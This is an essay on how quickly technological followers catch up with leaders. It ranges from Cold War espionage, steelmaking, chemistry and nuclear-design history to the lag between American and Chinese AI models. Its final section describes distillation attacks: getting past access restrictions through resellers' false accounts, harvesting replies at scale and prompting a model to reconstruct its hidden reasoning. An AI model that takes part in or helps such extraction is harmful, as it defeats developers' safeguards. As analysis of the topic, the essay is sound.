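In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used lags to consider whether the first project to build a machine much more capable than people might stay ahead long enough to become unbeatable. A table in the book gives the years in which different countries first had fission bombs, fusion bombs, satellite launchers, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles, and missiles carrying several warheads aimed at separate targets. The second country usually followed within a few years, and sometimes much sooner. The United States sent a person into space about three weeks after the Soviet Union did in the spring of 1961, while the Soviet Union took about five years to match American multiple-warhead missiles.

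These numbers suit Bostrom's question, because a leader's advantage depends on how long it is actually alone, whatever the reason. But they are a poor guide to how much followers learn. The three weeks in 1961 separated two programs that had been running in parallel for years, as the programs behind Celebrex and Vioxx had. China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union, and Britain and France never launched one themselves, though neither lacked information. The choice of rows also matters, because people remember a technology as a race when at least two countries pursued it hard, and lags are short in those cases. The choice of dates matters too, because experts disagree on which test counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

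## Natural experiments with stolen documents, instructors and secrecy

A natural experiment can show more about the value of help than a table of lags can. In such a case, an accident of history gave help to some groups but not to similar ones, so the results of the groups without help show roughly what the others would have achieved without it.

Economists have used natural experiments to study stolen documents, foreign instructors, refugee scientists and wartime secrecy. They measure productivity, patents or citations because nobody has comparable records of development time.

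### East German spies

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses a database in which the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, logged what its informants in the West sent home. The database lists 189,725 scientific and technical items from 1968 to 1989 and 2,968 informants, most of whom sent only a handful. The Stasi passed the material to state companies, which could also request specific items. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered manufacturing information and a chip.

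Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. They tested whether sectors that received more items over three years, relative to their output, had larger gains in total factor productivity relative to West Germany over the next three. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labour and machinery does not explain. They conclude that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

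That figure more than doubled between versions of the study. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) calculated that West German industry was 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989 and would have been about 3.1 times as productive without the spying, so the spying lowered the ratio by only 6%. East German productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the average sector. At that rate, two decades of spying raised productivity about as much as four years of growth would have by the lower estimate, and nine years by the higher one.

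Most of the gain came from a few items that the Stasi rated very valuable. Spying helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German level and had no clear effect in those furthest behind, which is further evidence that absorptive capacity matters. The gap with West Germany still widened in electronics, the Stasi's main target, though Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have widened much more without the stolen material.

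The main weakness is that the Stasi chose where to spy. The estimate is too high if the Stasi concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway, and too low if it concentrated on sectors in trouble. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation from informants already in place in 1970, and then only the variation from productive informants dropping out, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's material, and found no sign that any of them gained on West Germany when East German spying increased. But 16 sectors is a small sample, and the East German productivity figures were reconstructed later from the records of a planned economy.

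Spying may also have displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen items applied for fewer patents afterwards. A rise of 1.4 items per million euros of output, a typical variation in the data, was associated with a fall in patent applications of about half the East German average. The statistical evidence for this fall is weaker than for the gain in productivity, and companies can't patent what they have copied, so research may have fallen less than patenting did. If the estimated fall in patenting accurately reflects the fall in research, Glitz and Meyersson's simulations imply that the lost research offset about a quarter of what the stolen information contributed. The Stasi counted this displacement as a benefit, estimating that it had saved 75 million marks in research spending.

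*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examined 164 publicly known cases of spying on American firms between 1995 and 2024, 80% of them for the benefit of China. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, while firms targeted by spies who failed to deliver anything suffered no such fall. Yet Chinese exports in the targeted sectors showed no net gain over ten years.

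Exports are a crude measure of learning, since Chinese firms may have used what they stole to sell at home. Victims' losses are also a poor measure, because some thefts taught the recipient nothing about technology. In one case, a manager of an American sprinkler company's plant in China gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut the company.

### Soviet instructors in Chinese steel plants

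When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China in July 1960, it ended its help with steelmaking as well as with the bomb. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 steel plants that were meant to receive modern Soviet machinery, blueprints and about three years of training from Soviet experts. By then, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery and blueprints, and 115 had received neither and went on using old Chinese equipment.

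Much of the difference was due to bad luck. The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all supposed to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan before it left the Soviet Union. The instructors set out late, partly because their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. They had trained only the Baotou workers when Moscow recalled them. When Gardner Clark, a specialist in the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited in the early 1960s, he saw systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. He found the Tangshan plant equally modern, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output.

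The pattern held across all the plants. Machinery alone gave no significant advantage for the first two years, but by the seventh year plants with only machinery produced 12.0% more than plants with neither machinery nor instructors. That advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also had instructors produced 7.9% more than the machinery-only plants within two years, 19.1% more within 20 years, and 48.7% more after 40, with similar numbers of workers and similar amounts of coke and iron.

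Giorcelli and Li trace part of the early gain to specific practices. The instructors introduced a sampling method that cut the time to measure the composition of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while making it. They also taught engineers to maintain furnaces before they broke down. The later gains came from changes the trained plants made themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s they were more likely to adopt a new steelmaking process, replace obsolete Soviet equipment and train their own technicians. The machinery-only plants did not modernise any more than plants that had received nothing.

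This suggests that the most lasting value of know-how is the ability to make the next improvement without help. It doesn't show that instructors would have been useful without the machines, because no plant received training alone. The training also went beyond tacit knowledge, since it included classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a good manual could have explained the sampling method. The study measures the overall value of sending people, including everything they can explain, demonstrate or correct.

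Giorcelli and Li tested whether the government had favoured the plants that got more help. The three groups of plants had similar output trends in the five years before the Soviet deliveries, and afterwards the government gave them similar inputs and production quotas. Managers in a planned economy had reason to exaggerate output, but the figures come from internal reports that industry peers checked, and the state firms that received the steel could confirm the quantities.

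The greater weakness is that China was unusually isolated. A Western embargo lasted until at least 1978, so a plant that had Soviet machines but no instructors could not hire a foreign engineer to explain the machines. The gap between plants with and without instructors would probably have been smaller in a country where plants could buy advice.

### Refugee chemists

Unlike the instructors in China, who went home, the chemists who fled Nazi Germany stayed in their new countries. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of these became professionally active in the United States. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared 60 fields of chemistry in which these émigrés held American patents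 with 106 in which other German chemists held them but the émigrés did not. American inventors could read German chemists' patents in both sets of fields, but they could also work with the chemists only in the first.

After 1933, patenting by American inventors increased by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that Americans were about to enter anyway, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, before anyone could have chosen a field with emigration in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%. They think the émigrés ended up in less promising fields, partly because antisemitic employers kept them out of better ones, and that this made the first estimate too low.

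The increase came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Established American inventors did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors, and people who had worked with those co-inventors, became especially active after 1940 and remained active into the 1950s. The trained steel plants similarly went on to train others.

The estimate shrinks most when Moser and colleagues allow for each field's own growth trend before 1933, so some of the 31% increase may have been under way already. The increase also can't be the work of 26 people alone, because younger refugee chemists who were not yet professors were active in the same fields. The study leaves out physics because émigré physicists, who were central to the Manhattan Project, often worked in secret and rarely patented their work.

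### Secret patents

Secrecy orders allow the opposite test, because they withhold knowledge from possible followers. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and it delayed the patent while the order lasted. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) studies the more than 11,000 orders issued during the war, which applied to about one in 25 patent applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so how long an invention stayed secret depended largely on when its inventor had applied.

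Later patents cited long-secret inventions less often, apparently because few people had built on them. In an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from the American think tank ITIF. Firms that had received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. Large firms were less affected. In a case study of the chemical company Du Pont, Gross found signs that the orders had temporarily kept inventions off the market.

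To see whether the orders prevented leaks, Gross searched other patents and publications for technical terms that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. He seldom found them until the war was over. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but weaker evidence that no foreign government knew about them. The atomic bomb would have looked well protected by the same test while Soviet spies were sending home its description. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945.

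The effect of secrecy orders on later invention is hard to attribute to missing information alone, because an order also denied the inventor a patent and often customers. A firm might abandon a field because it could no longer make money there, even though its own engineers knew everything about the invention. Officials also chose which inventions to keep secret based on military importance, and the secret inventions of 1940 may have differed from those of 1945 in ways that affected their later citations.

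### How the effects compare

The table shows the main estimates, with the 13.3% for East German spying restated as a gain over what productivity would have been without the spying.

| Help | Comparison | What the economists measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen documents and samples | East German sectors that received more or fewer | productivity relative to West Germany, end of the Cold War | about 15% higher |
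| Machinery and blueprints | steel plants with them and plants with neither | steel output | 12% higher after 7 years, no clear effect after 20 |
| Instructors | steel plants with machinery and instructors, and plants with machinery only | steel output | 19% higher after 20 years, 49% after 40 |
| Refugee chemists | chemical fields with and without them | patents by American inventors | 31% higher |
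| Shorter secrecy | secret patents filed in 1945 and in 1940 | later citations | 15% higher |

Only the first three rows are similar enough to compare, since a patent or a citation can be worth a great deal or nothing. Over about 20 years, spying raised East German productivity by some 15%, and instructors raised the productivity of Chinese steel plants by about 20%. But East Germany received thousands of new items every year, while the instructors came once and stayed about three years, so their effect lasted longer relative to the effort involved. However, the spying estimate averages over all of East German industry, including sectors that the Stasi largely ignored.

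The Chinese study is the only one that compares two channels in the same industry. It separates the effect of people from the effect of objects, but it does not separate objects from written knowledge, because the blueprints came with the machines. The East German study isolates the effect of stolen information, though this included some samples. The study of the chemists comes closest to isolating the effect of people, because the written knowledge was available in both sets of fields.

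None of the four natural experiments isolates the effect of knowing that a technology works. People at the Chinese plants that received nothing knew that Soviet furnaces worked, Carl Zeiss Jena knew about the one-megabit chip when it ordered the documents, and American chemists could read about German inventions whether or not the inventors had emigrated. Wartime secrecy hid the existence of some inventions, but when the secrecy orders ended, outsiders could learn at the same time that an invention existed and how it worked.

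## Laboratory studies of learning from a product, a text or a teacher

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that it had kept secret for two years. Physicists in Britain heard in January that it worked, but the inventors' first journal article did not appear until June. Outsiders therefore knew that the laser existed months before they could read how it worked. When a wartime secrecy order ended, by contrast, they could learn both at once.

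In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the TEA laser reached seven British laboratories. Money and materials hardly limited who could build one. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Builders could easily tell when a laser worked, because the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

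Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Twice, people told Collins that they had failed to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

Collins located the laboratories by asking each one to name others, a method that could have missed a group working alone from the literature. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no such group.

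The articles failed partly because they did not mention that the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's upper electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The longer wire stopped their lasers from working.

Scientists also left some gaps deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it," and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Withheld information is still explicit knowledge, and the rule about the wire, like the remedy for the Iranian centrifuges, fits in a sentence once somebody has noticed it. Collins's study is therefore good evidence that the articles of the time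 were not enough, but weaker evidence that no article could be. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material as a result.

Sometimes even the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that followers had to match it very precisely. A British laboratory tried and could not do it. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both had succeeded completely. Collins estimated that talking to its British rival could have saved the struggling laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000. British universities seldom had such conversations because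 they saw one another as competitors.

While the Canadians were developing the laser, others told them, in writing and in person, that the principle could not possibly work. Most British physicists learned that it did from a short note in *New Scientist*, which Collins considered the one time journals had really mattered. However, a British government laboratory and a French one were probably working on the problem before the news came out, since they were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

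### Could people forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. If part of the knowledge needed to design a bomb exists only in people, it could disappear if countries stopped designing bombs and the experienced designers died without training successors. A later program would then have to reinvent the bomb, at least in part, instead of copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on nuclear testing could cause some of this loss even if countries kept their weapons.

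Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence came from designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers, and that the number was falling fast. According to Dennis, an American laboratory needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer.

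Livermore's early tests support the argument. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests fizzled, and one did not destroy the tower that held the device. However, Livermore had deliberately chosen designs and materials very different from those of Los Alamos, so the failures may reflect its ambition as well as its inexperience.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also cited the slowness of the Soviet and British copies, but this is weaker evidence, because the pace in both countries depended largely on the supply of plutonium. The designers they interviewed also had some reason to stress their own judgment when their profession was shrinking.

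Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters but thinks a lack of it slows a program without stopping it. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis believes this hardly sped up the Pakistani program, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. By Hymans's count, Pakistan succeeded about eight years later, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without China's help.

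MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed for an exception, as they found nothing to rule out people building a crude bomb fairly quickly if they were prepared to take short cuts. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent. But South Africa also had scientists who had been taught abroad. According to Carrigan, five of its laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, although most of what South African scientists learned abroad concerned peaceful uses. Carrigan found that successful nuclear programs almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They usually send some of their own scientists abroad early on and then bring them home.

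Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse involves dismantling the materials and institutions of a weapons program and changing how people think about the weapons, as well as losing the skills to make them. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the physics in textbooks would survive, and so presumably would the knowledge that bombs work. A program starting after disarmament would have both, but nobody who had designed a bomb. Livermore had already tested a similar situation in the 1960s.

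### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, American analysts used "Nth country" for whichever country might be next to get the bomb. That spring, Livermore assigned two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from public information. The physicists could use computers and unclassified technical help, and the weapon had to be powerful enough to matter militarily. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Livermore had expected the work to take a year, but it took three, with about three person-years of effort, and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has released about the project.

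The managers tried to keep the laboratory's own knowledge out of the experiment. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them whether an idea was right. The isolation was not perfect, since they worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discussed possible security leaks there and in the published literature.

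James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told Dobson and Selden after their last briefing at Livermore that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. A State Department notice also called the design workable.

Wellerstein (2012, *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*) thinks the experiment does not prove that bombs are easy to design. Two scientists who reviewed the design for Livermore wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers, and that the physicists' confidence in the strength of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Censors have removed most of the reviewers' reasons. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, compared with the dozen or so the planners wanted. Frank probably knew the laboratory's calculations,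 so his verdict carries weight, but "order of magnitude" could also describe a much weaker explosion than the physicists predicted. Livermore's first two tests had also shown that capable people can design a bomb that fails.

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden thought they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read everything published since 1945 on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. The experiment cannot show how much each advantage helped, because no similar group worked without knowing that a bomb could be built. The physicists' ability also mattered. All three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

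The physicists also never had to make nuclear material or hardware. An appendix to their report estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run them. Design was therefore a small part of the job, as it had been in the Manhattan Project. They chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem. The reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results.

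If the design would have worked, losing every experienced designer might delay a later program by only a few years, and the program could do the design work while it built its plants. But the physicists saw no way to take the next step, designing a credible hydrogen bomb, without testing.

### Paper planes, baskets and stone tools

Psychologists and anthropologists have compared ways of learning under more controlled conditions, using tasks simple enough to repeat many times. Most wanted to know how human tools improve over generations. In a typical experiment, people do a task one after another, and each newcomer can learn something from those who went before. *Emulation* means learning from the finished product, *imitation* means watching someone make it, and *teaching* means getting help from someone who has already done it.

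Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen first showed that results improve along chains of learners. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, their participants built paper planes to fly as far as possible, or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay to stand as tall as possible. Later participants did better than earlier ones in the same amount of time. In 2009 Caldwell and Millen compared chains whose members could see only the finished planes with chains whose members could watch others build them or be taught. The planes improved under all these conditions.

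In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) chose a less familiar task than making paper planes, because most people have made one before and the folds reveal the method. Their 190 participants had five minutes each to build a basket from any of 13 materials and then used it to carry as much rice as possible over five metres. Most worked in three sets of ten chains, with six people in each chain. Newcomers could inspect earlier baskets in one set, watch people build them in another, and talk to someone who had just built one in the third. Another ten people worked alone and built six baskets each.

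Later baskets held more rice in all four groups, and the researchers found no significant difference in improvement between the groups. The chains may still have gained from earlier members' work, because the last person in a chain had never built a basket before, while people working alone had already spent 25 minutes building when they started their last one. With only ten chains or people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

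Teaching improved durability. Excluding the first basket in each set, only one of 50 baskets in the teaching chains broke, compared with 10 of 50 when people had watched, 14 of 50 when they had inspected earlier baskets, and 15 of 50 when they had worked alone. The teaching chains also made six of the ten best final baskets. Measuring only how much the average basket carried would have missed these benefits, just as measuring only the first two years of output would have understated how much Soviet instructors helped Chinese steel plants.

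Other experiments found that seeing the finished product was not enough. In 2013 Maxime Derex, Bernard Godelle and Michel Raymond had people build virtual fishing nets on a computer. Those who could see how others built their nets did better than people working alone, but those who could see only the finished nets did not. Everyone improved with practice. Zwirner and Thornton question whether a task on a screen uses the same abilities as making a real object.

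In one experiment, people built a weight-bearing device from clay and reeds. Designs improved along the chains when people could watch one another, but not when they saw only finished devices. Those who saw the devices didn't know how well they had worked, unlike participants in the paper plane and basket experiments. An object may therefore be worth much less to a follower who cannot tell whether it is a success. Zwirner and Thornton found a related effect, in which people who knew that the previous basket had performed badly changed more of the materials.

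In 2015, Thomas Morgan and colleagues compared five ways of learning to make simple stone tools, the most of any study in this section. The tools are made by striking a stone so that sharp flakes break off. According to *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, novices learned by reverse engineering, by emulation without teaching, from basic visual teaching, from teaching with gestures, or from teaching with gestures and speech. The researchers ran six to eight trials of each method, in which a tutor passed the skill to an apprentice. The skill was passed on better with each step from reverse engineering to speech, though not every step was statistically significant. Zwirner and Thornton summarise the result more strictly, reporting that spoken teaching improved the novices' work, while emulation and imitation did not.

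None of Morgan's chains surpassed the expert who started it. The skill decayed as it passed from novice to novice, and teaching only slowed the loss. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted a similar loss in bomb design, although their designers would have had years, not minutes, to train successors. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, repeated the comparison with thirty novices who learned by copying, from gestures or from speech. They gave everyone stones of the same shape and size, and interpreted their results as support for the idea that toolmaking helped language to evolve.

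| Task | Finished product | Watching someone make it | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper planes | improved | improved | improved |
| Rice baskets | improved | improved | improved, and baskets broke less often |
| Clay-and-reed device | did not improve | improved | not tested |
| Virtual fishing nets | no better than working alone | better than working alone | not tested |
| Stone tools | no clear gain | no clear gain | better, especially with speech |
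| Simple knots | enough | enough | not needed |
| Complex knots | not enough | not enough | needed |

### When the product is enough

The usual explanation is that only some products show how they were made. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, a 2018 study of tool-making crows, calls tasks with such products transparent and other tasks opaque. A beginner can unfold a paper plane to see how to make one. A finished stone tool doesn't show how hard its maker struck the stone or at what angle, so the beginner needs to see the process or have a teacher.

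This explanation can become circular if researchers call a task opaque only after finding that people fail to learn it from the product. For example, Zwirner and Thornton offered 13 materials to make the rice basket task more opaque, but the study of crows lists the baskets among transparent tasks, where learning from the product works. To be useful, a theory would have to classify a task before anyone runs the experiment.

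Caldwell and colleagues varied the difficulty within one kind of task, tying knots. People could learn a simple knot by looking at a tied one or watching someone tie it, but they needed active teaching to learn a complex one. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* describes this experiment as showing that teaching is necessary for complex skills. The result suggests that people learn less from looking at a product as the number of steps needed to make it grows, even when every part of it is visible.

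People can also learn something from a product that they would not have thought of alone. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (2017), children aged four to six built towers. Children who had seen no example built low towers and never used a tripod, but others who saw a tripod design copied it without watching anyone build it. The researchers included the first group because earlier experiments lacked one, which made it hard to tell whether a chain of participants had produced anything that one person could not easily have invented.

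People can copy a technology without understanding it. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 overview of these experiments, technologies can improve even when nobody knows why a change helps, as long as people copy the versions that work best. Tupolev's engineers likewise reproduced parts of the B-29 without knowing the reasons for every design choice.

All these tasks are tiny compared with developing a bomber or a bomb, and participants had little time and no specialist training. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* calls for caution with any such simplified simulation. An industrial follower can also analyse a product with instruments, run its own tests and hire experts, so a large laboratory may be able to understand a task that is opaque to a volunteer.

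The distinction still fits the copied machines and materials. Engineers could measure a B-29's panels, but having a sample of the Nene engine's turbine alloy or of Fogbank did not show them how to make it.

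## How fast AI developers catch up with one another

When a company sells access to an AI model over the internet, rival engineers can test the model within hours of its release. They usually cannot see how the developer trained it or what its weights are, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. The industry calls a model closed if its developer keeps the weights private and open if anyone can download them. The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open ones are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States.

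### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the reasoning that led to good answers more likely. OpenAI reported that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, just over four months later.

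| Date | Event | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, and uses it on a mathematics model | none (seven months earlier) |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its first reasoning model | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | The Chinese company Alibaba previews its own, QwQ | 11 |
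| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI opens the full o1 to outside developers | 14 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, a general model | 15 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1, which it built on V3, with the weights and a paper on the method | 19 |

DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, and correctly answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, very speculatively, that training o1 took ten times as many.

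Parallel work probably explains most of the speed. DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning to train models to reason since before o1 existed, and two Chinese companies could hardly have gone from nothing to a working preview in ten or eleven weeks. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. R1 was built on V3 and appeared only 25 days after it, so even o1's full training method could not have brought R1 forward much unless DeepSeek had settled for a weaker starting model. Similarly, a bomb design could not have helped Kurchatov before he had plutonium.

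DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's o1 that the approach kept improving results at a larger scale, which was a reason to spend more on it, but it did not learn the method. Outsiders were guessing whether o1 searched through many lines of reasoning or whether OpenAI had used a second model to grade every step. DeepSeek wrote in its paper that it had tried both ideas without success, and that rewarding correct final answers was enough to make long reasoning emerge. A company that started after January 2025 therefore had the method, the model's weights and knowledge of two ideas that had failed, which was far more than DeepSeek had got from OpenAI.

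Epoch AI cites the rush of reasoning models after o1 as evidence of a demonstration effect, or "four minute mile" effect. That may be right for developers who began late. The dates show that news of o1 did not prompt DeepSeek and Alibaba to start their work, but not whether it sped that work up.

Access to OpenAI's models could also have saved DeepSeek time. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. DeepSeek had denied part of this in 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, although the web text used to train V3 probably included some AI-written material. Both accounts could be true if the collected answers went into other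 models. Researchers elsewhere soon repeated R1's training on small models, so the method does not depend on OpenAI's answers, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek used them.

### How long the lag is now

The four-month lag was short. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known answers, and puts the smallest gap between open and closed models at around the time of R1. The lag depends on how one measures ability, because a follower catches up when its model matches a level that the leader's model reached earlier.

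Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The open models were also 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months.

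Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. In the May 2026 scores, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released that April, falls between American models released in August and November 2025, which puts it five to eight months behind.

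The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The odds of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only two months behind. CAISI had fixed its own list in advance and included tests that developers could not have seen.

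Estimates of how far GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, lags behind depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of an American model from December 2025, six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February, four months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and got 3.4 months.

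| Measured by | Follower | Latest figure | Lag in months | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | open models | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the strict rule | 3 (2023–October 2025) |
| CAISI, general ability | best Chinese model | June 2026 | 6 | 8 (April 2026) |
| UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, hacking | open models | June 2026 | 4 to 7 | 6 to 10 |
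| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, hacking | open models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | none |

These figures do not show a steady trend. The two government institutes found a shorter lag than before, Epoch AI found a slightly longer one, and the October estimate is at the upper end of the British range. The true lag may be longer than any of these estimates, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models and followers seem to focus their training more on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

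Headlines about a vanishing gap are based on the difference in test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Scores can converge because a test has become too easy. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 to 97% in mathematics, within a few points of GPT-5.5, but only 44% on a private software test on which GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

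### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the strict sense, the trainer uses the stronger model's probability for every possible next word, but a rival normally sees only text. The rival first needs access to the stronger model. The American developer Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so developers there have gone through resellers who run networks of false accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Engineers then write prompts that exercise one skill, such as fixing software, and send tens of thousands of variations. They save the replies, including the reasoning steps if they can get them. They continue training their own model on these examples, adjusting its weights slightly each time to make it more likely to give the same reply to the same prompt. They can also have the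 stronger model grade their model's answers and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

A follower can learn more from a model's reply that includes its reasoning than a novice can learn from a finished stone tool, because the reply records each step. That explains why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and why one of Anthropic's rivals, according to Anthropic, asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

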